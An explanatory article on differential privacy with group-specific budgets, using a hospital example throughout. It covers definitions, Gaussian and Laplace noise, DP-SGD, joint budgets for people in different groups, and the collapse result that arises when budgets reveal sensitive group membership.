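# Group-specific privacy budgets: differential privacy with a different guarantee for each group

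## Differential privacy and its single budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the published result of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. A number called the privacy budget, ε (epsilon), sets the limit, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records to predict who will return within a month. Some patients would not mind if other people learned about their broken wrist. Others have a diagnosis that they have kept from their employer and family, and want to be sure that nobody can use the model to identify them. Differential privacy usually gives all 10,000 patients the same budget. A group-specific guarantee modifies this by making the budget depend on the group a record belongs to.

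Even a total can reveal information about one person. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer that pays for its employees' health care and can therefore see how many of them are currently receiving prenatal care. If that count goes up on the day a new employee starts, or on the day she takes off for a medical appointment, the employer learns something about her. Adding random noise to each published count obscures such changes, and differential privacy provides a precise way to determine how much noise is enough.

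### The definition

Differential privacy is defined using pairs of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. With add/remove neighbours, one dataset is the other plus one person's data, so their sizes differ by one. With replacement neighbours, one person's record is replaced with somebody else's, so the sizes match. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the add/remove version unbounded differential privacy and the replacement version bounded differential privacy. Under the bounded version, a hospital can publish its number of records without noise.

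Papers often do not make clear whether they use the add/remove or the replacement convention. The difference matters when comparing budgets. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a budget of 1 under add/remove guarantees only a budget of 2 under replacement.

Now let M be a randomised computation, which the literature calls a mechanism. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

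P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, the inequality limits how much more likely any output can be with a person's record than without it. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in the data, then after seeing the output the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure the patient is there if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if ε is 1, and 95% sure if ε is 3. These limits hold even for an attacker who already has every other record, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets.

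The δ allows the ε bound to be exceeded by a small probability. It should be well below one over the number of records; Steinke suggests 10⁻⁶ or less. Otherwise the definition would allow a mechanism that picks one of the 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole file. Changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/10,000, so this mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

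Differential privacy limits only the effect of each person's own record on the results, so it does not prevent harm that would occur without that record. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premium of a man it knows to smoke, whether or not he took part, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

### Sensitivity and noise

How much noise a statistic needs depends on how much one record can change it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) gave a general method for setting the noise on this basis. The sensitivity of a function, Δ, is the most its value can change between two neighbouring datasets. A count of patients with some condition has sensitivity 1. The average of n numbers between 0 and 1 has sensitivity 1/n under replacement. If one sums the changes over all cells,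 a table that counts patients in disjoint categories has sensitivity 1 under add/remove and 2 under replacement, because the replaced person leaves one cell and the new one may enter another.

The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer and adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If 130 of the hospital's patients have hepatitis C, removing one of them lowers the count to 129. With ε = 1 the noise has scale 1, and the probability density of the answer 132 is 0.068 if the true count is 130 and 0.025 if it is 129. The ratio is e, about 2.7, which is the permitted maximum, and no other answer gives a larger ratio.

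The published count will be off by more than 3 about one time in twenty. If the budget is cut to 0.1, it will be off by more than 30 just as often. The noise is no smaller for a small group, so an error of 30, which would hardly matter for a count of 5,000, would make the figure for hepatitis C close to useless.

The Gaussian mechanism instead adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It can never satisfy the definition with δ = 0, because the ratio between the two bell curves, one centred on 130 and one on 129, grows without limit far out in the tail. Answers that far out almost never occur, and a positive δ covers them. The mechanism works much better for many releases from the same data, and showing this requires another way of measuring the distance between distributions.

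### Rényi divergence and adding up budgets

For a given output y, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under x and its probability under x′. It is a random quantity, since y is. Pure differential privacy (δ = 0) caps its worst value. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that summarise the whole spread of it. For two distributions P and Q and an order α above 1,

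D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^α], with y drawn from Q.

As α approaches 1 this becomes the average privacy loss, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the worst case. Between these limits, higher orders give more weight to rare, revealing outputs.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, used the family to define zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. A mechanism has zCDP budget ρ (rho) if, for all neighbouring datasets, the Rényi divergence between its outputs is at most α times ρ at every order α above 1. The definition fits Gaussian noise exactly. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres Δ apart have a divergence of αΔ²/(2σ²), so a Gaussian release with sensitivity Δ has

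ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

To get back to the more familiar pair, choose a δ and compute

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the hepatitis count with σ = 5, ρ is 1/50, or 0.02. At δ = 10⁻⁶ that gives ε ≈ 1.07, and at δ = 10⁻⁹ it gives ε ≈ 1.31. Each value of ρ corresponds to a curve of (ε, δ) pairs. The formula slightly overstates ε, and tighter conversions exist.

For a single count, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 5, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at almost the same ε. Gaussian noise does better when the hospital publishes many counts. If one release has budget ε₁ and another ε₂, the two together have ε₁ + ε₂, and zCDP budgets add in the same way. Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts, and any one patient might be included in all of them. With Laplace noise and a total ε of 1, each count gets a budget of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 141. With Gaussian noise and a total ρ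 of 0.02, each count gets 0.0002, and the standard deviation is 50. For a fixed total budget, the standard deviation of Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of releases, while that of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root.

This adding up is why the word "budget" fits, and Dwork and colleagues already described a sequence of queries as spending a budget. Whoever runs the system decides how to divide a fixed total, and Steinke points out that this is a value judgement about which results deserve to be accurate.

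Processing an output without going back to the data cannot weaken the guarantee. An ordinary guarantee also covers several people at once, but more weakly. For k people, the budget ε becomes kε, and ρ becomes k²ρ. If each member of a family of four in the hospital's data has ρ = 0.02, the family as a whole has ρ = 0.32, which raises ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ from about 1.1 to about 4.5. This property is called group privacy. It differs from a group-specific guarantee because everyone in the group has the same individual budget.

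### One step of private training

A model is harder to publish than a count, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one patient's record can shift the trained parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, got around this by limiting each record's influence at every step of training. Their method, DP-SGD, is now standard. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one (the direction in which the error on that example grows fastest), and moves the model's parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

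In one training step at the hospital, the program might use a sampling rate of 1%, so each of the 10,000 records enters the batch independently with that probability and the batch has about 100 records. The program computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch, then clips the gradients. With a clip norm of 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. Next, the program sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise's standard deviation is the noise multiplier times the clip norm, so a multiplier of 4 gives a standard deviation of 4. Finally, the program divides the noisy sum by 100 and uses the result to update the model.

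Because of the clipping, adding or removing one patient changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1. Each step is then a Gaussian release with Δ = 1 and σ = 4, and if every record took part, its ρ would be 1/32. Over 10,000 steps, ρ would add up to about 312, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives an ε of more than 400, too large to protect anyone. Sampling reduces this privacy loss. Each step has a 99% chance of leaving out a given patient's record, and an attacker who sees the result does not know which steps included it. For small budgets, sampling at rate q multiplies a step's budget by roughly q.

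A privacy accountant is a procedure that adds up the privacy loss step by step. Abadi and colleagues built one that tracks the loss at many orders, much as Rényi divergence does, and it gives ε ≈ 1.26 for these settings. The best earlier general theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run, so a good part of the gain came from better accounting. Their calculation assumes that each record enters each batch independently, but in practice they shuffled the records and split them into batches for speed.

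The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows the full training method, and may have supplied the rest of the training data. Real attackers usually have less knowledge and control.

A membership inference attack uses access to a trained model to guess whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that the attack could work against models from Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. The test data included hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the dataset is itself sensitive.

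### One budget for everyone

This protection reduces accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the noise in DP-SGD often degrades a model's performance significantly, and that the result depends heavily on the clip norm, the noise multiplier and the batch size. The hospital has to add more noise when the budget is smaller, which raises the question of whose wishes should determine the budget.

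*Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that a uniform budget has to match the person with the strongest privacy expectations, because any larger budget breaks the promise to that person. The paper measures the resulting loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It gave 34% of the images a budget of 1, 43% a budget of 2 and 23% a budget of 3. Ordinary DP-SGD, which had to use a budget of 1 for every image, classified 52.8% of the test images correctly. Versions of the method that respected each image's own budget reached about 58%. The budgets in this experiment were assigned at random. Among real patients, the people who want the most protection may also be the ones with unusual records, so the gain could be different.

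A hospital can avoid the strictest budgets by leaving out the data of the people who demand them. For this reason, Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, consider the strictest-person rule too naive a baseline. If one patient insists on ε = 0.01 and the other 9,999 are content with 1, keeping that patient makes the noise on an average a hundred times larger, while dropping one record barely affects accuracy. With preferences like those in the CIFAR-10 experiment, though, the hospital would discard a third of its data, quite possibly from the patients with the conditions it knows least about. To keep every record under one budget, it has to set that budget for the patient who demands the most privacy, and the extra noise makes the model less accurate for everybody.

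## What a group-specific guarantee promises

A group-specific guarantee is ordinary differential privacy with a separate budget for each group. Suppose a hospital lets patients ask for extra protection when they register. It could set a budget of 0.1 for the patients who ask and 1 for the rest, then publish one set of results computed from everyone's records. Each patient would have the protection of an ordinary guarantee at their own budget.

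### The definition

Let U be the set of all possible records, divided in advance into groups U₁, …, U_k that do not overlap. Each group i has a budget ε_i, and the list of these budgets is the budget vector. With add/remove neighbours, a mechanism M satisfies the group-specific guarantee if, for every group i, every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ whose differing record is in group i, and every set S of possible outputs,

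P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε_i) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

whichever of the two datasets has the extra record.

Ordinary differential privacy applies the same ε to every pair of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. A group-specific guarantee instead applies the budget of the group that record belongs to, and the rest of the definition is unchanged. M still processes all the records together and produces a single output, and the records that D and D′ share can come from any mixture of groups. A patient who ticked the box therefore has a budget of 0.1 no matter how large the other patients' budget is or what their records contain, even if the attacker knows all of those records.

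The protection still covers only the effect of a person's own record. Suppose this patient has a brother in the lenient group, and the published results reveal that the brother has Huntington's disease, which is hereditary. The attacker then knows that the patient may have it too. A larger budget for the lenient group makes such disclosures more likely, and the patient's own small budget does nothing to prevent them.

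The same guarantee can be written with Rényi divergence. Choose an order α above 1 and give each group a limit ε_i(α). For neighbouring datasets whose differing record is in group i, the requirement is

D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ε_i(α).

The zCDP form has one number per group, which covers all the orders at once:

D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ α · ρ_i for every α above 1.

Both forms must also hold with D and D′ swapped, because Rényi divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a mechanism adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 when a certain patient is in the data and 4 when she is not. If the dataset without her comes first in the formula, the divergence is finite at every order. If the dataset with her comes first, it is infinite from an order of about 2.8 upwards, because the wider noise sometimes gives answers so extreme that the narrower noise would almost never produce them. No finite ρ_i covers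 this mechanism, although it passes a check in the first direction alone. *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (Fitzsimons, 2026) defines "group-wise zCDP" over fixed, disjoint groups and limits the divergence in both directions at every order. Its budget also shrinks as a group grows; if each group's budget is constant instead, the definition becomes the one above.

Each group's budget can be converted from one form to another separately. Bun and Steinke proved that pure ε-differential privacy implies a zCDP budget of ε²/2, so a group with ε_i = 1 has ρ_i = 0.5. In the other direction, the usual conversion from ρ to ε applies to each ρ_i.

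Some papers use replacement neighbours instead. Cyffers and Ziani fix a vector with one budget for each position in the dataset, so replacing the record in position i changes the data but not the budget. For the hospital, this amounts to swapping a patient for another in the same group. Such swaps never change group sizes, so the hospital could publish them without noise, which it could not do under add/remove. If a replacement also moved the record into another group, it would be unclear which of the two budgets applies.

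### Three papers from 2015

Three papers in 2015 used budgets that differ between records, and each attached the budget to something different. Ebadi, who co-wrote one of them, describes the three papers as independent work in a later doctoral thesis.

Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015), in *Conservative or Liberal?*, give each user a separate privacy budget. They cite surveys in which people fall into clusters by their attitude to privacy, from "privacy fundamentalists" to people who hardly care. In their "personalized differential privacy", a privacy specification assigns every user a positive number. When two datasets differ by the addition or removal of one of a user's records, the differential privacy inequality must hold with that user's number as ε and with δ = 0. Jorgensen and colleagues expect the numbers to lie between 0.01 and 1, and they doubt that ordinary users could choose one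 sensibly. They imagine an expert assigning numbers to labels such as low, medium and high, and users choosing a label, which would in effect sort the users into three groups.

This definition gives each person a budget, but neighbouring datasets differ in a single record, and Jorgensen and colleagues allow a person to have several records. If a shop's customer has a budget of 0.1 and 20 purchases in the data, that budget applies to each purchase separately. The purchase history as a whole has a weaker guarantee, with a budget of 2. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) addresses this by enforcing personalised budgets for records and users at the same time.

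*Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec, 2015) attaches the budget to single items of data. A dataset can be one person's profile, such as the web pages that a user of the bookmarking site Delicious has tagged. Two profiles are neighbours if they differ in the value of one item. The owner gives each item i a weight v_i between 0 and 1, and the item's budget is ε · v_i. A weight of 1 keeps the ordinary budget ε and a weight of 0 means complete privacy, so the weights can only strengthen the protection. The groups here are classes of data. For example, a user might give medical bookmarks a weight of 0.1 and everything else a weight of 1.

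This does not hide a topic that runs through the whole profile. Alaggan and colleagues point out that if a profile contains only pages about cancer, any service useful to its owner has to reveal some of that. They also want only an item's owner to know its weight, whereas Jorgensen and colleagues treat the budgets as public.

Ebadi, Sands and Schneider (2015), in *Differential Privacy*, used a function that assigns a non-negative budget to each possible record. Their definition has δ = 0 and add/remove neighbours. Of the three definitions, it is the closest to the group-specific one, which is the special case where all possible records in a group have the same budget.

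They mainly wanted to track the privacy loss of each record. They describe an analyst who studies people with AB-negative blood (about 0.6% of the population) on Monday and smokers on Tuesday. A system with a single budget counts both studies against everyone, although most people's data went into neither. With a budget for each record, a query about AB-negative people uses none of anyone else's budget. If Monday's study has ε = 0.5 and Tuesday's has ε = 1, then AB-negative smokers have a total of 1.5, other smokers 1, other AB-negative people 0.5, and everybody else 0. The single-budget system would report 1.5 for all of them. Ordinary private queries on parts of a dataset therefore give a group-specific guarantee automatically, and each group's budget is the sum of the ε values of the queries on its records.

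Later work varies what the budget depends on. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) uses zCDP to define a closely related guarantee, in which a public rule sets each record's budget according to its contents.

### A total with two caps

The simplest way to give two groups different budgets in one release is to limit how much each record can change the result, with a different limit for each group. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the total cost of last year's treatments, in thousands of euros. Group A is the patients who ticked the box, and the program counts at most 1 (€1,000) for each of them. Group B is everyone else, and the program counts at most 2 for each. It sums the capped costs and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 4.

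Adding or removing a patient from group A changes the total by at most 1, and a patient from group B changes it by at most 2. The formula for a Gaussian release gives

ρ_A = 1²/(2 · 16) = 0.031 and ρ_B = 2²/(2 · 16) = 0.125.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ these correspond to ε ≈ 1.23 for group A and ε ≈ 2.52 for group B. The two groups share one total with one noise term, so the difference between the budgets comes entirely from the caps.

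An attacker who knows every record except one may want to find out whether that last patient is in the data. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess for a patient at the cap is right 55% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. These figures are lower than one might expect from the values of ε, because ε describes rarer and more revealing outputs.

The two groups' budgets differ by a factor of 4 in ρ but only about 2 in ε, because ε grows roughly as the square root of ρ when budgets are small. A statement that one group has "twice the budget" of another is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies ρ or ε.

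The hospital could also have given everyone ρ = 0.031. With a cap of 2 for all patients, it would have had to double the noise to σ = 8. With a cap of 1, it could have kept σ = 4, but the total would have left out more of group B's costs. Using a different cap for each group avoids both problems, though the total still leaves out any costs above €1,000 for each group A patient.

### Between two uniform guarantees

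Any group-specific guarantee lies between two ordinary ones. Write ε_min for the smallest budget in the vector and ε_max for the largest.

An ordinary guarantee at ε_min implies the group-specific one. To prove this, take any two neighbouring datasets, and let i be the group of the record in which they differ. The ordinary guarantee gives

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε_min) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ ≤ exp(ε_i) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

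since ε_min is at most ε_i.

The group-specific guarantee implies an ordinary one at ε_max. Any two neighbouring datasets differ in a record from some group i, so the inequality holds with exp(ε_i), and therefore also with exp(ε_max). The same two arguments work for zCDP, with α · ρ_i in place of the exponentials.

Alaggan and colleagues state both facts for their weights. Ebadi and colleagues prove the upper one, and Jorgensen and colleagues use the lower one to justify their Minimum baseline, which runs an ordinary mechanism at the strictest user's budget.

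Neither implication holds in reverse. The total with two caps satisfies the budget vector (0.031, 0.125) but does not give everyone a guarantee of 0.031. If the program had counted up to 2 for every patient, everyone would have had a guarantee of 0.125, which exceeds group A's budget of 0.031.

A hospital that already gives every patient the guarantee its strictest patient wants has kept its promises to all of them, so it would adopt a group-specific mechanism only to get more accurate results. A group-specific guarantee is still differential privacy, so theorems that assume an ordinary guarantee apply to it at the largest budget, ε_max. This is also the only single figure the hospital can honestly quote for all its patients. Quoting 1.23 for the total above would overstate the protection of group B. If one group's budget is very large, the ordinary guarantee at ε_max promises almost nothing,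 although the strict group's own guarantee still holds.

### One person from each group

Ordinary group privacy, which limits what an output reveals about several people at once, extends to people from different groups. When δ = 0, their budgets add. Ebadi and colleagues show that if two datasets differ in several records, the probability of any output changes by at most a factor of exp(the sum of those records' budgets). Two patients with budgets of 0.1 and 1 have a joint budget of 1.1.

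The zCDP version takes a little more work. Let P be the distribution of outputs when both patients are in the data, R the distribution without the patient from group A, and Q the distribution without either of them. Bun and Steinke proved that, for any k above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ kα/(kα − 1) · D_β(P‖R) + D_{kα}(R‖Q), where β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1).

The datasets behind P and R differ in a group A record, so D_β(P‖R) is at most β · ρ_A. Those behind R and Q differ in a group B record, so D_{kα}(R‖Q) is at most kα · ρ_B. Substituting these gives

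D_α(P‖Q) ≤ α · [ρ_A · k/(k − 1) + ρ_B · k].

This holds for every k above 1, so one can choose the k that makes the bracket smallest, which is k = 1 + √(ρ_A/ρ_B). The bracket then equals ρ_A + ρ_B + 2√(ρ_A ρ_B), and so

ρ_pair = (√ρ_A + √ρ_B)².

For the hospital's total, k is 1.5 and ρ_pair is 0.281. A direct calculation gives the same answer, because removing both patients changes the total by at most 3, and 3²/(2 · 16) = 0.281. The formula is therefore exact for Gaussian noise and cannot be improved in general. Ignoring the groups and applying the ordinary rule for two people at the larger budget would give a looser bound of 4 · 0.125 = 0.5.

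The joint budget is larger than ρ_A + ρ_B, which is 0.156. Budgets add when the hospital publishes two separate results about the same person, each with its own noise. Here two people can shift the same total in the same direction, and the total has only one noise term, so their shifts add. Each person's shift is proportional to the square root of their ρ. For n_A people from group A and n_B from group B, the same argument gives a joint budget of (n_A√ρ_A + n_B√ρ_B)². A family with two members in each group has a joint budget of 1.125.

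The pair formula matters most when two people share a secret. Suppose a woman in group A and her husband in group B were both treated for the same infection. Her own record has ρ = 0.031, but the infection appears in both records, so the relevant limit is on what the total reveals about the couple. That limit is ρ = 0.281, nine times as large. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 3.88 for the couple and 1.23 for her record alone. Most of the increase comes from her husband's choice of group, over which she may have had no say.

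### Notions that are easy to confuse with it

Fitzsimons notes that a "group-wise" guarantee differs from group privacy, which concerns several people's records changing together. Several other notions also let protection vary between people, or sound as though they do.

*Per-instance privacy* measures the privacy loss for one person in one dataset. In the hospital's total, a group A patient whose treatment cost €200 changes the result by only 0.2, so her own ρ is 0.2²/32, or 0.00125, a twenty-fifth of what the guarantee allows for her group. For a total, the loss depends only on the patient's own costs, but for a fitted model it also depends on the other records, and a patient who closely resembles the others usually loses less privacy. A group-specific guarantee, by contrast, covers every dataset the hospital might have held and every record a person in the group might have had. Because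 the per-instance figure depends on the actual data, publishing it can itself reveal information about them.

*Individual accounting* keeps a running total of each person's privacy loss over a series of computations. Cyffers and Ziani describe its goal as tracking how much budget each data point has actually used. The budget vector sets limits in advance, and individual accounting can check each person's privacy loss against them. For example, ProPer, the system that Ebadi and colleagues built, gives each record a starting budget and deducts from it whenever a query uses the record. When a query would take a record over its limit, ProPer silently leaves that record out. According to Ebadi's thesis, ProPer does not refuse the query because, if an analyst had aimed it at one person, the refusal would show that the person was in the data.

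*One-sided privacy* protects only the records that a policy marks as sensitive. Replacing a sensitive record with any other record can make no output more than exp(ε) times less likely, but the definition doesn't limit how much more likely an output may become. With ε = 1, a program could publish each non-sensitive record unchanged with probability 63% and never publish a sensitive one. An attacker then learns little from a record's absence about whether it was sensitive, because 37% of the non-sensitive records are missing too.

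In *public-plus-private data*, some records need no protection. Cyffers and Ziani treat this as a budget vector in which the public records have an infinite budget. For example, the hospital might combine its own patients' records with a dataset that another hospital has already released.

These last two notions change which datasets the definition compares. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis that classifies variants of differential privacy, separates such variants from those that change how much privacy loss the definition allows. Its section on the latter, *Variation of privacy loss (V)*, points out that a definition which only changes the neighbours has the same limit for all of them, so it cannot express different levels of protection. A more general approach uses a function that gives the maximum loss between any two datasets. A group-specific guarantee with δ =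 0 fits this approach, with the sum of the differing records' budgets as the function. Giving a group an infinite budget has the same effect as leaving its records out of the comparisons, so the two kinds of variant overlap in that case.

Individual differential privacy, as defined by Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues in *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016), gives everyone the same ε rather than a separate budget. The inequality has to hold only between the hospital's actual dataset and its neighbours, whereas the ordinary definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. Soria-Comas and colleagues argue that people deciding whether to take part care only about what their own participation changes in the real data. The narrower requirement lets the hospital fit the noise to its own dataset. Suppose it has 99 yes/no answers, coded as 1 and 0, and 90 of them are yes. Changing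 one answer cannot move the median, so the hospital can publish the median without noise. Ordinary differential privacy would still require noise, because one person could change the median of another possible dataset, with 50 yes and 49 no.

It is hard to accept the claim by Soria-Comas and colleagues that this definition protects individuals as well as ordinary differential privacy does, and that only groups of people lose their guarantee. Suppose an attacker knows 98 of the 99 answers, of which 50 are yes and 48 are no. If the last answer is yes, there are 51 yes answers, no one person can change the median, and the hospital publishes exactly 1. If the last answer is no, the split is 50 to 49, one person could change the median, and the hospital adds noise and publishes something like 1.37. The attacker therefore learns the last person's answer with certainty. The definition allows this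 because it compares the two datasets using the noise chosen for one of them, although the hospital would have chosen different noise for the other. A group-specific guarantee with finite budgets and a small δ rules this out for every group, because it fixes the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing the noise, before comparing any two datasets.

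## When group membership is itself secret

People may want to keep their membership in a group secret, and a group-specific budget can reveal it. If the hospital gives a budget of 0.1 to patients with HIV and 1 to everyone else, anyone who learns a patient's budget learns whether that patient has HIV. A clinic that promises extra protection to undocumented immigrants has the same problem. Letting patients choose their own budgets also reveals information, because people with something to hide will tend to ask for more protection. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) gives the example of Alice, whose concern for her privacy rises sharply after she visits an oncologist, so anyone who notices the change can guess the reason.

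### What a fixed budget vector leaves open

Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025), in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, point out a gap in the version of the guarantee that fixes one budget for each position in the dataset. At the hospital, a program that prints the whole budget vector would show who has HIV, yet it satisfies this guarantee perfectly because its output does not depend on the data.

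Their other example looks more like a real statistic, though they admit it may seem contrived. Everyone with some condition demands a budget of 0, and everyone without it accepts an infinite one. A program takes the average of the yes/no answers, weighted by each person's budget, and adds noise that shrinks as the total budget grows. It then limits the result to between −1 and 3. If at least one person lacks the condition, the total budget is infinite and the program publishes an exact number. If everybody has it, the total budget is 0, the noise is unlimited, and the result is either −1 or 3. An observer who sees −1 or 3 therefore knows that everyone in the data has the condition, although they all asked for complete privacy. The definition doesn't rule this out because nobody in this population could have had different data and the same budget, so the dataset has no neighbours.

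### The collapse result

An obvious repair is to make the budget part of the record and let the two change together. A record becomes a triple (x, ε, δ), and neighbouring datasets may differ in all three parts of one record. Each pair of neighbours now involves two budgets, and a cautious designer would let the stricter one govern:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(min(ε, ε′)) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + min(δ, δ′).

A patient with HIV would want this, since it applies her own budget of 0.1 to hiding whether she has HIV. But Cyffers and Ziani show that it removes almost all the benefit of having two budgets. They credit the result to Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao, and wrote out a proof because specialists knew the result but had no public source to cite.

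Let (ε*, δ*) be the strictest budget that a record may have. Take any two neighbouring datasets D and D′, which differ in the record at position i, and build a third dataset D″. It matches the other two everywhere except at position i, where it has a record with budget (ε*, δ*). D and D″ are neighbours, and the stricter budget of the pair is (ε*, δ*), so

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε*) · P[M(D″) ∈ S] + δ*.

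D″ and D′ are neighbours for the same reason, so

P[M(D″) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε*) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ*.

Substituting the second line into the first gives

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(2ε*) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + exp(ε*)) · δ*.

The mechanism therefore gives everybody an ordinary guarantee with budget 2ε*, even if their records have larger budgets. With ε* = 0.1 and δ* = 10⁻⁶, every patient at the hospital has a budget of 0.2 and a δ of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. An attacker who starts out 50% sure of something about a patient can become at most 55% sure, even if that patient would have accepted 73%. For a simple count, two budgets can at best halve the Laplace noise needed with a single budget of 0.1, although a budget of 1 would normally reduce it to a tenth.

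The proof assumes that neighbours come from replacing a record, that the budget may change along with the data, and that the stricter of the two budgets governs each pair. Any record could be replaced by one with the strictest budget, so the intermediate dataset D″ always exists. The proof works for any statistic the hospital publishes and any number of patients with the strictest budget. It holds even if nobody in the actual data has HIV, because any patient might have had it. If the hospital also let patients ask for a budget of 0, with δ* = 0, the output could depend on nothing in the data except the number of records.

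### Ways round the collapse

Cyffers and Ziani, like most of the literature, drop the first premise and fix the budget vector in advance, so D″ is no longer a neighbour. This works well if the budget is unrelated to the data, for example if the hospital assigns budgets by lot. This approach does not protect the budget or anything an observer can infer from it.

The hospital could also keep budgets that depend on the diagnosis and promise protection only within a group. It would compare an HIV-positive patient's record only with other possible HIV-positive records. That would hide her viral load and missed appointments but not the fact that she has HIV, and the hospital could publish a list of the patients in each group without breaking its promise. This does little harm if the groups are already public, as age bands often are. For undocumented immigrants, the guarantee would hide a family's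 income but not their immigration status, which could get them deported.

Add/remove neighbours avoid the second premise, because each pair involves only one budget, and they protect membership to some extent. An attacker who does not know whether a woman with HIV was ever a patient learns very little about whether she was, because her presence has a budget of 0.1. But an attacker may already know that she was a patient and want to learn only her diagnosis. Moving her record from one group to the other takes a removal and an addition, so the budgets sum to 1.1. (For zCDP, the pair formula gives (√ρ_A + √ρ_B)².) An attacker who starts 50% sure that she has HIV can then become 75% sure, and one who starts at 1% can reach 3%.

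Most of that 1.1 comes from the lenient group's budget. If she had been HIV-negative, her record could have had a larger effect on the results, so the absence of that effect is evidence about her diagnosis. Chaudhuri and Courtade give the extreme case, with budgets of 0 and infinity. The hospital may then publish every HIV-negative patient's record unchanged, and anybody who is known to be a patient but is not on the list must have HIV. To protect the diagnosis itself with a given budget, a hospital has to keep the sum of the two groups' budgets no higher than that budget. If it promises 0.3 for the diagnosis and 0.1 for the strict group, the lenient group can have at most 0.2.

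### When the demand for privacy follows the data

The difficulty first came up in work on paying people for their data. In Ghosh and Roth's model, a hospital already knows a yes/no fact about each patient, and an analyst pays for an estimate of how many answers are yes. A patient who values her privacy at v loses v·ε when the estimate uses her data with budget ε, and the payment has to cover that loss. Ghosh and Roth found good mechanisms for the case where only the answers are private. They also proved that no mechanism can produce a useful estimate if the valuations are private too and can be arbitrarily high.

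The proof starts from the fact that a useful estimate requires the patients' budgets to add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, however much they value their privacy. If every patient values privacy at a million euros or more, the analyst has to pay at least about 288,000 euros, and any smaller payment has probability zero. Under pure differential privacy, an outcome with probability zero for one dataset has probability zero for every dataset. Since the valuations are now part of the protected data, the analyst can never pay less than that, even when no patient cares about privacy. Repeating the argument with higher valuations rules out every finite payment. A ceiling on valuations would avoid this, but patients above the ceiling would decline to take part, which would bias the estimate.

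This proof uses δ = 0 and assumes that outsiders can see the payments. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) removes both assumptions, but it also requires that patients who do not care about privacy have no reason to lie about that. Its proof starts with n healthy patients who are indifferent to privacy. It changes the first into an HIV-positive patient who places an enormous value on privacy, then lowers that value to zero, and does the same with each of the others. The mechanism cannot pay the very private patient more than it pays an indifferent one, because the indifferent one would then claim to be private. The published count must therefore depend very little on her data. Each of the 2n steps changes the probability of any set of outputs by less than 1/(6n), so together they change it by less than a third. A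 count of patients with HIV would look much the same whether everyone had the disease or nobody did. The very private patient serves as an intermediate step, as D″ does in the collapse proof.

Nissim and colleagues avoid their own result by comparing fewer pairs of patients. They assume that HIV-positive patients value privacy at least as much as HIV-negative ones, and compare an HIV-positive patient only with an HIV-negative patient whose valuation is no higher. The hospital can then count everyone with a very high valuation as HIV-negative. This gives those patients perfect privacy under the weaker comparison, but the count misses every HIV-positive patient among them. If all the HIV-positive patients value their privacy that highly, the hospital publishes zero plus noise. Nissim and colleagues add that the assumption is unsuitable where the valuation is itself sensitive.

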